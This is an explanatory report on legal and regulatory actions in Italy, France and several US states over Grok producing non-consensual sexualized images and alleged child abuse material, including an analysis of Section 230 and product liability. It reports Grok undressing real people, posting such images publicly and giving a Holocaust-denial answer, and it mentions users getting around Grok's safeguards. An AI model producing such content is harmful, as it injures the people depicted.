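Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted more cautiously toward Grok than toward ClothOff, a smaller nudification site run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. In October 2025 it ordered ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025). For Grok it issued only a warning, which it adopted on December 18, before the surge, and publicized on January 8. The Garante later described the warning as directed at users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and ClothOff, with a reminder to providers about how they design these tools (Garante Privacy, 2026).

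Ireland's leading role in regulating X probably explains much of the difference between the Garante's treatment of Grok and of ClothOff. The Garante was working with the Irish regulator on X, according to Reuters' *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content* (2026), whereas ClothOff's operator was based outside the EU. ClothOff's purpose was also to undress people in images, so stopping it prevented little lawful use.

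South Korea's privacy regulator began a preliminary review of Grok in January, according to *Grok under South Korean scrutiny after reports of sexually exploitative AI images* (Lee, 2026). The regulator does not appear to have announced a result.

### Who controls the processing?

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that only follows a controller's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. Two parties can be controllers together.

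If a man uploads a colleague's photograph to Grok's website and asks for a picture of her undressed, he chooses the photograph and the purpose. xAI chooses the model, its training data and which requests to refuse, and its computers make the picture. The companies emphasize the man's choices. Their argument has some force, because nobody would hold the maker of ordinary photo-editing software responsible for every picture someone alters on a laptop.

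But the maker of that software may never receive the photograph. xAI does, and its privacy policy says it may collect users' images and Grok's outputs to provide, analyze and maintain its service, which are the company's own purposes. ANPD also argued that the platform can't present itself as neutral, because the harm is possible only because of the processing built into the model. The companies' position is weakest for public replies, since xAI runs the account that posts the pictures.

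Holding the company responsible would not mean that Grok needed consent from everyone in a group photograph before brightening it. A company could rely on legitimate interests for a harmless edit like this, because it barely affects the people pictured. Legitimate interests would almost certainly not justify a sexualized edit. Canada's rules allow a similar distinction, because the form of consent depends on how sensitive the information is.

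The company's responsibility would not excuse the user either. The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal or household reasons, so the user might be exempt if he kept the picture to himself, but he could hardly claim the exemption after posting it publicly. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the tools. If regulators treated the user as the only controller, nobody might be responsible under data protection law for a picture made in private.

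The Canadian finding supports holding the companies accountable, and Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads it as a warning to AI developers about foreseeable misuse. But the finding does not bind courts or regulators in other countries. An English court could decide the question in Jess Asato's claim against xAI, which includes alleged breaches of data protection law.

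## Why are French prosecutors investigating X and Elon Musk?

Paris prosecutors suspect X and xAI of complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material and of spreading sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. They opened their investigation in January 2025 after complaints about X's algorithm, and later extended it to Grok's output. In May 2026 they asked investigating judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The judges had not publicly announced a decision by early December. This case could end in a prison sentence, unlike those before Ofcom and the European Commission.

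### From the algorithm to Grok

On January 12, 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris public prosecutor's office received two reports about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, and the other from a senior official at a public institution. Bothorel also complained about Musk's personal interventions in running the network, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026).

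In July 2025 the prosecutors assigned the case to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The two main suspected offenses at that point were tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. X denied the allegations. It said the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about all users' posts, and that it had refused.

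Grok became part of the case in November 2025, before the surge. It had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Grok's account later posted that the answer was wrong, according to *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026). Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the human rights group LDH filed a complaint over a Grok post, according to its *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026).

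On January 2, 2026, the day French ministers reported Grok's sexual deepfakes, Bothorel and another lawmaker, Arthur Delaporte, also contacted the prosecutors. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that the prosecutors added the new facts to their existing investigation of X. This tied the sexual images to an older dispute about political speech.

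### The suspected offenses

By May 2026 the list had grown to nine entries, published by Parquet de Paris (2026). They fall into five groups:

- **Images of children:** complicity in possessing pornographic images of minors, and in distributing them as part of an organized group.
- **Sexual deepfakes:** distributing sexual montages or AI-generated content online that shows a person who did not consent.
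- **Holocaust denial:** disputing crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok.
- **Data and algorithms:** tampering with a data-processing system, extracting data fraudulently, collecting personal data unlawfully, failing to secure it, and violating the secrecy of private correspondence.
- **Illegal transactions:** running an online platform to enable them, as part of an organized group.

The prosecutors used the word "complicity" only for the images of children. For sexual deepfakes they listed distribution itself, which fits the public replies on X, where xAI's own account posted the pictures. Press reports often apply "complicity" to the deepfakes as well.

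### What prosecutors would have to prove

Article 121-7 of the French Penal Code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offense. For the images of children, prosecutors would therefore need to prove that an offense took place, such as a user possessing or sharing an illegal picture, and that X or xAI knowingly helped.

Knowledge is likely to be the hardest part to prove. Quartz (2026) describes allegations that Musk and X knew how people were using Grok. Musk's jokes about bikini pictures show that he knew about edits of adults, but not that he knew about CSAM. The companies' position is weaker from December 28, when Grok generated a sexualized image of two young girls and, by their own account, the companies began investigating. They introduced the first technical restrictions eleven days later. Prosecutors could argue that the companies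 knowingly kept the tool running during those days, while the companies could reply that they were working on a fix.

The "organized group" element also requires a group or an agreement formed to prepare an offense, so failing to stop users would not be enough. No published document shows that anyone at xAI planned to distribute CSAM.

As prosecutors describe it, the offense covering deepfakes of adults requires sexual content and a lack of consent, but not nudity. Some of Grok's bikini pictures might therefore count, though a court would have to decide whether each one was sexual. The basic offense carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, itmania.hu reports.

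A company is criminally liable in France only if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offense on its behalf. Controlling the companies would not by itself make Musk guilty, so prosecutors need evidence of what he personally did or knew. They summoned him and Yaccarino as the "de facto and de jure" managers of X at the time of the events, but Yaccarino left in July 2025, before Grok posted about Auschwitz and before the number of sexualized pictures surged. She was in charge that spring, when people were already using Grok to undress women.

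### The search and the summons

On February 3, 2026, the gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Europol sent a specialist analyst to help examine Grok's algorithms, according to Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026). The search could give investigators evidence that outside researchers lack, including internal records of what X knew, but they have not published what they found.

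Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on April 20, and X employees as witnesses that week. The prosecutors described their approach as "constructive" and said the executives could explain how they planned to comply with French law. X called the search "staged" and denied any wrongdoing. Musk called it a "political attack".

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came. Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) notes that they had no obligation to attend, so their absence is not evidence of guilt. According to *Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok*, an Agence France-Presse report, the prosecutors said only that they had "taken note of the absence of the first people summoned" and that the investigation would continue.

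Musk had a practical reason to stay away. In 2024 the same cybercrime unit had Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, arrested when he landed near Paris. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thinks there was no real chance of this happening to Musk, because he has American citizenship and Washington's support, whereas Durov is a French citizen. Uren also considers Telegram's record worse, since large criminal marketplaces flourished there while X enforced its rules imperfectly. The comparison is less favorable to X on the sexual images, because Grok generated them itself, whereas Telegram was under investigation for what its users did.

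### The investigating judges take over

On May 6 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The case had been a criminal investigation since 2025, so Quartz was wrong to write that the authorities had upgraded it to one. The prosecutors had only asked the judges to place Musk under formal investigation, but Bernama reported that France had opened formal proceedings against him.

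Formal investigation, or *mise en examen*, requires serious or consistent evidence that someone may have taken part in an offense. The judges can still drop the case instead of sending it to trial. The request covers Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and their parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. If they don't answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk therefore can't avoid formal investigation by staying in the United States, although his absence would make a sentence much harder to enforce.

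In August, unconfirmed press reports suggested that magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offenses instead of a host. Hosts normally have legal protection as long as they play no active role in selecting or approving content (Godard, 2026, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*). Losing that protection could expose X to heavier penalties and, in theory, even a block in France.

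Later that month, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that Brousse, the head of the cybercrime section, was about to publish a book, *Cybercombattante*, calling for Musk's formal investigation. Her office had already requested this in May. Publishing a book about an open case makes it easy for X to argue that she is not impartial, but the decision is no longer hers. French judicial investigations are confidential, so the judges may have acted since then without any public news of it.

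### Did Musk encourage the controversy to raise X's value?

In March 2026 the newspaper Le Monde reported that the prosecutors suspected a financial motive. The prosecutors confirmed this the next day, saying the deepfake controversy "may have been deliberately generated in order to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI, as CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) reports. They pointed to the stock-market listing planned for June by SpaceX, which now owned both companies. They had alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, on March 17.

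The known evidence comes largely from Musk's own public posts. He defended Grok's permissive image rules, reportedly shared an AI-made picture of Keir Starmer in a bikini, and celebrated Grok's position in app download rankings, according to The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts*. Prosecutors compared such posts with a sharp rise in downloads, according to Salvioli's *Musk and inflated valuations*. Sensor Tower also measured strong growth in January, confirming the rise.

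A financial motive is also plausible. Salvioli puts xAI's valuation at $250 billion, despite revenue of $210 million and a cash burn of $9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. A company valued at more than a thousand times that revenue depends heavily on investors' hopes, which a fast-growing app helps sustain.

But none of this shows that Musk planned the controversy. Users were already asking Grok to undress people when he joined in, and he would have posted much the same things whether he had arranged the publicity or was just enjoying it. Internal messages about using the outrage to raise the valuation would be much better evidence, but the prosecutors have not published any.

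SpaceX warned investors that the investigations could lead it to lose access to certain markets, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of what Musk expected in January, because it came months later and US law requires companies to disclose such risks. Still, provoking regulators around the world would have been a strange and risky way to try to raise the company's value.

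None of the nine suspected offenses is market manipulation. Le Monde reported that the judges could still examine financial motives, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*. Musk responded to the referral to US authorities with an insult in French. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an investigation based on the referral.

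### Is the case political?

The US Justice Department sided with X on the wider investigation. It rejected several French requests for help, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives, in an April letter seen by the Wall Street Journal, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). The department accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas", contrary to the First Amendment. Musk shared the news and wrote, "Indeed, this needs to stop."

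The prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees an independent judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). The cybercrime unit has also investigated Telegram, TikTok and Coco, a French-language website that closed in 2024, which makes it harder to argue that the unit singled out Musk.

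The American objection has some merit in the original case. A politician from the president's party complained about which views X promoted, and investigators then sought access to the algorithm. Holocaust denial is generally lawful speech in the United States. The prosecutors have also said they want platforms to comply with French law, which gives some support to the letter's charge that France is "regulating through prosecution".

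The objection is much weaker for the sexual images. The First Amendment does not protect child pornography, and Congress has made it a crime to publish certain sexual deepfakes without consent. The Justice Department refused to help with any part of the investigation, including the parts about conduct that American law may prohibit. The French prosecutors made that refusal easier by keeping all the allegations in one case.

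### The pursuit of individual users

Police can also investigate the people who asked for the pictures. Irish police had 200 investigations involving Grok in January 2026 and 244 by March, about half of them concerning CSAM. Many cases never reach the police, so these figures don't measure how many people in Ireland misused Grok.

These cases are simpler than the one in Paris in one respect, because a written request to undress a named woman is direct evidence of what the user wanted, whereas French prosecutors have to establish what a large company and its managers knew. But police first have to identify the user, and may need account records from X to do so. Each case also stops a few people at most, while a change to Grok affects everyone who uses it.

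There appears to be no publicly known conviction outside the United States for making or sharing a picture with Grok. xAI has sued a user it accuses of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

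## What do American states accuse Musk's companies of?

Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's companies of assuring the public that X and Grok were safe while leaving out basic safeguards. The two states filed separate lawsuits on November 23, 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. Baltimore had sued on similar grounds in March. All three cases are civil and rely on consumer protection law, so the courts could order the companies to pay money and change their products but could not send anyone to prison.

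### What a state has to prove

Every American state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether through a false statement or an omission. Definitions of unfairness vary more from state to state. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

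A state that relies on these laws does not have to prove that any particular picture was illegal, so it avoids Ofcom's difficulty over which pictures count as intimate images. If a company announces that its tool no longer undresses real people, and the tool then puts a woman in a bikini, the announcement was false even if the picture is legal where she lives.

But these laws mainly protect a company's customers. A woman who has never used X did not rely on its promises, so a claim of deception fits her case poorly, even if Grok digitally undressed her. A claim of unfairness fits better because she had no way to avoid the harm. Either way, civil penalties normally go to the government, not to her.

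The size of a penalty depends on a simple multiplication:

total penalty = number of violations × penalty per violation

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation and intends to prove the number at trial, Rankin reports. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. For example, ten false statements would cost $25,000 if each were one violation, but the total would be $5 billion if the court instead counted two million users who might have relied on them. Virginia has reason to prefer the second method, and its attorney general, Jay Jones, says he is seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", according to his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

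### California and the letter from 35 attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14. He said xAI "appears to be facilitating the large-scale production" of non-consensual intimate deepfakes and invited potential victims to file complaints, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok Over Undressed, Sexual AI*. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand, not a court order. California does not seem to have sued by late November, if the Virginia and Oregon cases were the first by any state.

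On January 23, the attorneys general of 31 states, three territories and Washington, D.C., wrote to xAI together. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina led the group, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026). The Oklahoma Attorney General's Office's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* lists what they wanted xAI to explain:

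- how it would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images or CSAM
- how it would remove the pictures Grok had already made
- how it would act against the users who had requested them
- how it would let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content.

The last demand would have helped women like Mikomi, the costume performer who tried and failed to refuse edits, but people could still have saved her photograph and uploaded it to Grok's website.

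xAI had already met with some of the attorneys general to describe its efforts. They welcomed the meeting but thought the problem was not fully solved, partly because X had not acted on some people's requests to remove pictures. Having created these tools and let them "run rampant for a time", they wrote, xAI had to do more than switch them off, according to Kelley Drye. Virginia and Oregon both signed the letter, so xAI knew of their concerns ten months before they sued.

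### Baltimore's lawsuit

Baltimore sued X Corp., SpaceX and two xAI companies on March 24. Its lawyers said it was the largest city to sue xAI over Grok's deepfakes, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Baltimore argues in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) that the companies' own rules misled the public. The city quotes X's rules, which stated a policy of "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and allowed adult nudity only with consent. The companies could reply that the rules prohibit certain conduct but don't guarantee that nobody will engage in it. That defense is reasonable for an ordinary social network but weaker here, because xAI's own account was posting the pictures.

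The most specific promise in Baltimore's complaint is that Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". The city attributes this promise to the companies, but the website it cites does not have one of xAI's usual addresses. If someone else runs the site, xAI did not make the promise.

Baltimore also quotes Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, who told a Senate committee in January 2024 that X's ban on child sexual exploitation could extend to computer-generated images. Her testimony shows that X understood the danger of fake images, but it is poor evidence that she misled anyone about Grok, which had no image generator until seven months later. The city also treats Grok's posts about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, although a chatbot generated them.

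The unfairness claim is stronger because it does not depend on what anyone read. Baltimore argues that people cannot reasonably avoid the harm, since Grok can make a picture of someone without her participation or knowledge. It also objects to the January 8 paywall, which it says turned a widely abused feature into "a premium offering".

Baltimore estimated how many residents were affected by scaling an estimate of 104 million X users in the United States down to the city's population, which gave 175,000 to 180,000 accounts. The city says these people were "directly exposed" to Grok's content or to the risk that someone would alter their photographs. The claim about risk is fair, but having an account does not mean that someone saw the pictures. The distinction could matter if the court counts violations by the number of people exposed.

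The city wants civil penalties for each violation, restitution, an order against further violations and the profits the companies made from them.

### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Jones filed Virginia's case against SpaceX, X and xAI in a state court in Richmond. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, filed in Multnomah County, which includes Portland. Oregon is suing SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that carry xAI's newest name, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026).

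Oregon did not sue Musk himself. In January, Winters (2026), who directs AI and privacy work at the Consumer Federation of America, had urged regulators to hold individuals at the company accountable for "foreseeable and purposeful choices".

**Missing safeguards.** Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several industry-standard protections, including adequate red-teaming (in which testers try to make a product misbehave before its release), filters on requests and finished pictures, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks users developed. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers designed their products to prevent sexualized images, and that Musk's companies "declined to implement these safeguards" and were slow to respond when users openly traded ways around Grok's limits.

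Reuters' January tests support part of this, since three rival chatbots refused every request. But xAI told Canada's privacy commissioner that it did filter requests and outputs, so the two sides will probably argue in court more about whether the filters were adequate than about whether they existed.

Virginia goes further and alleges that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM", according to Harrison Dupré. No published document shows that xAI wanted users to make images of children. Virginia may not need to prove that xAI wanted this, because the state can argue that the companies willfully misled consumers, regardless of what they intended Grok to produce.

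Oregon cites reports of child exploitation that X Corp. and xAI sent to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. The companies submitted 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88 percent. Either more abuse or better detection could explain the rise, since a company can report only what it finds.

The poor quality of the reports is a clearer problem. Oregon says xAI has sent more than 135,000 since the start of 2025, but that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Harrison Dupré calls the rest "completely useless", which may be too strong because investigators can sometimes get the missing details later. But each delay leaves a child without help for longer.

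**False assurances.** Virginia and Oregon both say the companies' promises about safety misled users. Like Baltimore, Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy and xAI's ban on sexualizing children. Both states also rely on X's more recent announcement, on January 14, that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes.

X's announcement is probably the states' best example, because it described a technical fact that outsiders could test. Virginia objects that people could still make such pictures in the standalone app and on the website. X could answer that its promise covered only the Grok account on X, so the announcement was literally true. But the announcement may still have been misleading under consumer protection law because of what it left out, if ordinary users took it to mean that Grok no longer undressed people.

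Virginia alleges that the companies saw "a market opportunity for more profits" and weakened safeguards to attract users to a "lagging product". It says people kept making non-consensual pictures after the paywall was introduced, and that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". Oregon similarly argues that the Spicy setting was meant to distinguish Grok from its competitors. It cites filings in which SpaceX reported that X and Grok had a combined 550 million or so monthly users, about 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features.

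The two main accusations are in some tension, because if xAI openly advertised a setting for nudity, it can hardly have hidden from the public that Grok made sexual pictures. The states can reconcile them, since a company can advertise sexual images of fictional adults while promising to protect real people. But the states need to show that users believed the promise despite the advertising and Musk's jokes about bikini pictures.

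### What the states want

Besides the $2,500 penalties, Virginia wants the court to forbid further violations and make the companies give up any "ill-gotten gains". Oregon asks for a similar order, a civil penalty for each violation, the companies' gains, its legal costs and a jury trial. It puts its claim at more than $1 million, which is a minimum and not an estimate of the final sum.

Recovering the gains could be difficult because an X subscription includes much more than image editing. The states would have to work out how much of the subscription income came from people who paid to undress someone in images.

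Court orders could matter more than money for people at risk. A court could require xAI to install specific safeguards and penalize it for ignoring them, which Canada's privacy commissioner could not do. A vague order to stop misleading consumers would achieve less, because the companies could comply by promising less instead of improving Grok.

### X's reply

The company answered the same day with a long statement posted on X and emailed to Newsweek. "Protecting children is non-negotiable," it began. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-made, and said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok.

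It blamed users for the abuse, saying that those who tried to make this material with Grok Imagine had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it promptly tightened its protections when some users succeeded, and that it continues to test and adjust them as abusers change tactics. It also said it would keep working with the authorities and wanted offenders prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

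The statement responds to some of the states' allegations and leaves others alone.

| Allegation | The company's reply |
|---|---|
| Grok lacked adequate filters | Classifiers screen every request and check every finished picture |
| The companies were slow to fix known workarounds | They "acted promptly" and keep adjusting the protections |
| X and Grok became a haven for abusers | The company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement |
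| Tips about child exploitation lacked key information | No direct reply |
| The January 14 announcement misled users | No direct reply |
| Weak safeguards and the paywall served to raise profits | No direct reply |

The company's reply about filters is the most substantial because it describes checks on both the request and the result. If those checks work, a careful developer should have them. But the company describes them in the present tense and does not say whether they worked the same way in December 2025, the period that matters most for penalties.

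"Promptly" is hard to accept, because eleven days passed before the first technical restriction. Undisguised requests also still worked in the Reuters tests in late January, which counts against the claim that abusers had to work hard.

The wording is also narrower than X's promise in January. The company says its protections are designed to refuse requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". The January promise covered bikini pictures, which the company may not consider explicit.

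The company's view that users are responsible has some support, since users chose the victims and some committed crimes. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against people it accuses of using its platform to make such material, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). But punishing those users would not resolve the states' cases, which concern what the companies told everyone else.

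A press statement is also not a legal defense, and neither deadline for responding to the lawsuits had passed by early December. Virginia normally gives defendants 21 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit, and Oregon gives them 30.

### Could the states win?

Virginia can take encouragement from a Richmond court's decision to let the state's consumer protection case against TikTok continue on every count. The court held that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, blocked the claims, according to *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office. The case went ahead even though using TikTok, like using much of X, requires no purchase.

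The court decided only that Virginia's allegations against TikTok were enough for the case to proceed, not that they were true, and another judge could see X's statements in the Grok case differently. Virginia will also need more evidence than it has published. Both November complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism, Rankin notes, and the states would need internal documents to show what the companies knew when they made their promises.

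Such cases can produce large settlements. States accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of knowing about harm to young users while deceiving the public, according to *Attorney General Jones Issues Statement at Start of Trial Against Meta*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office. Virginia has since announced a $353 million child-safety settlement with the company. The sum is a poor guide to what X might pay, because the conduct was different and Meta had failed to stop the states' case before trial.

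In August, before Virginia and Oregon sued, SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). Its legal disputes at the time included patents and privacy as well as Grok's deepfakes.

### Federal agencies and party politics

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair and deceptive practices. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited the law that gives the agency this power, along with a federal law on children's privacy, when it asked the agency to investigate in August 2025. The agency declined to comment in January, but this does not show whether it acted, because it usually keeps investigations confidential.

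The Justice Department has sided with X abroad by refusing to help the French prosecutors and supporting X's appeal against its EU fine. Those decisions concern foreign governments' power over an American company, so we can't infer from them whether the department thinks Grok broke American law.

The group behind the January letter included Republicans such as Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma and Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, who was one of its leaders. Their involvement is evidence that the lawsuits by Jones and Rayfield are not partisan, although both are Democrats and Musk has been a prominent ally of a Republican president. Rayfield repeated the letter's phrase "a feature, not a bug" in November.

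Of the 23 Democratic attorneys general in office at the time, 21 signed, compared with ten of the 27 Republicans. Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican-led states, did not sign. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to confront Musk, but others may have thought that X's new restrictions had dealt with the problem.

An earlier letter, which addressed the whole industry and did not single out Musk, drew wider support. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned xAI and eleven other companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey joins coalition demanding companies end predatory AI interactions*. West Virginia's Republican attorney general signed that letter but not the one about Grok.

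Jones's Republican predecessor, Jason Miyares, brought the TikTok case under the same Virginia law, so the legal theory is not partisan. Politics may help explain which attorneys general sued Musk's companies, but the courts will have to decide whether those companies misled their users.

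## Who answers for an image, the user or the company?

Under American law, the user and the company can both be liable for the same image. X and xAI say users are responsible for the illegal images they request, while victims suing in the United States say xAI is responsible too, because its model made the images. Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services, probably does not protect xAI for images Grok generates. Most of the rulings reported in the victims' cases by early December 2026 concerned procedure, such as where the plaintiffs could sue and whether they could stay anonymous.

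### The two positions

X warned in early January that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. The comparison suits X's legal position, because Section 230 most clearly covers content that users upload. If a man makes an undressed picture of a colleague on his own computer and uploads it, X only hosts it.

The comparison between prompting Grok and uploading a picture is a fair reason to punish the user, who wanted the picture and caused it to exist in both cases. It fits the company less well, because X receives a finished picture when someone uploads one, but xAI's computers generate the picture when someone prompts Grok.

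Victims argue that xAI is the author of the images and not just their host, so Section 230 does not apply. They also argue that Grok is a defective product, which could make xAI liable even for an image nobody published. xAI has denied responsibility and said that users generated the images, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Courts often hold two parties responsible for one injury. In many U.S. states, a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver can sue both the driver and the bar that kept serving him. Holding either the user or xAI responsible for an image would therefore not clear the other.

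### How Section 230 works

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". So X is generally not liable for a defamatory post by one of its users, although a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints.

The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. Several parties can therefore be providers of the same content, and the law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create.

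Section 230 never blocks federal criminal prosecutions, but courts have generally applied it to civil lawsuits, even when the plaintiff relies on a criminal statute. This matters for people suing over CSAM, because some of their claims rely on criminal statutes.

### One picture, step by step

Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself in a dress on X. A stranger replies, tagging Grok and asking it to edit the photo to undress her, and Grok posts an altered picture in the thread.

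| Step | Who supplies the content | Is it "provided by another"? |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | The woman | Yes |
| The request | The stranger | Yes |
| The altered picture | Grok, using the photograph and the request | Disputed, but probably not for xAI |
| The public reply | xAI's Grok account, on X's network | Probably not for xAI; arguably yes for X Corp. |
| Later copies | Users who repost or upload the picture | Yes for X Corp., which hosts the copies |

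The photograph and the request are ordinary user content. Neither would normally give the woman a claim against X anyway, because the photograph is harmless and the request, however unpleasant, is only text.

Responsibility is disputed because Grok generates part of the image itself. When a stranger asks for a sexualized image of a real woman, the idea is the stranger's and the face is hers, but the model generates the body.

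X Corp. and xAI are different legal entities, so X Corp. could argue that the picture in Grok's public reply came from "another" provider, xAI, and that X only displayed it. The argument fits the wording of the law, but a court might reject it because X built Grok into its network and added the "Edit Image" button. xAI can't make the same argument because it runs the account that posted the picture.

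### Is Grok's output "provided by another"?

The best argument for xAI is that Grok is a neutral tool. In 2008, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on Roommates.com, a housing site that made users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and filtered listings by the answers. The court held that a site loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", but it still protected Roommates.com for what users wrote in an open comment box.

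xAI could compare Grok to the comment box. Grok edits photographs in countless lawful ways, and it undresses someone only if a user asks. Courts have also protected some automated output. In 2016, a federal appeals court protected Google after a search result ran together two pieces of text from a website and made a man appear to have been involved in a child indecency case.

Grok returns a picture the user did not have, whereas a comment box displays the user's own words and Google's search result used text already on the website. Without the model, there would be only a clothed photograph and a request, and usually neither is illegal. The model adds the nudity that makes the picture harmful, which looks like a material contribution.

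xAI could reply that without the user's request there would be no picture either. That is true, but it shows only that the user also contributed. A company loses protection if it is responsible even "in part".

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. None of these statements binds a court, and courts give little weight to legislators' later comments when interpreting a law.

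Some defenders of broad protection worry that if AI companies were liable for every harmful output, they might refuse many lawful requests as a precaution, and small developers might not be able to afford the lawsuits. This is a serious concern for chatbots that summarize news or discuss public figures, but a weaker one for tools that undress real people in photographs, because refusing to do so prevents little useful work.

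Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X Corp.'s claim that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. That law makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes, so the ruling does not settle who counts as the provider of a picture that Grok generates.

Even if Section 230 doesn't apply, xAI can argue that the First Amendment protects Grok's output as speech. It has challenged Minnesota's new nudification law on free-speech grounds. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (September 4, 2026) reported that Judge Donovan Frank had refused to suspend the law. xAI had not shown that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm, so he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

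### Grok as a defective product

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that defective products cause. A plaintiff can argue that a product's design was unsafe or that the company failed to warn people about its dangers. To support a design claim, she usually tries to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Negligence claims involve a similar comparison. By a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution when

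cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose checking each finished picture costs one cent, and one unchecked picture in 1,000 causes harm that a jury values at $1,000. The expected harm is then $1 per picture, or 100 times the cost of the check. These figures are invented, and a real check would miss some harmful pictures and block some harmless ones. But the check would be worthwhile unless the harm were very rare or very small.

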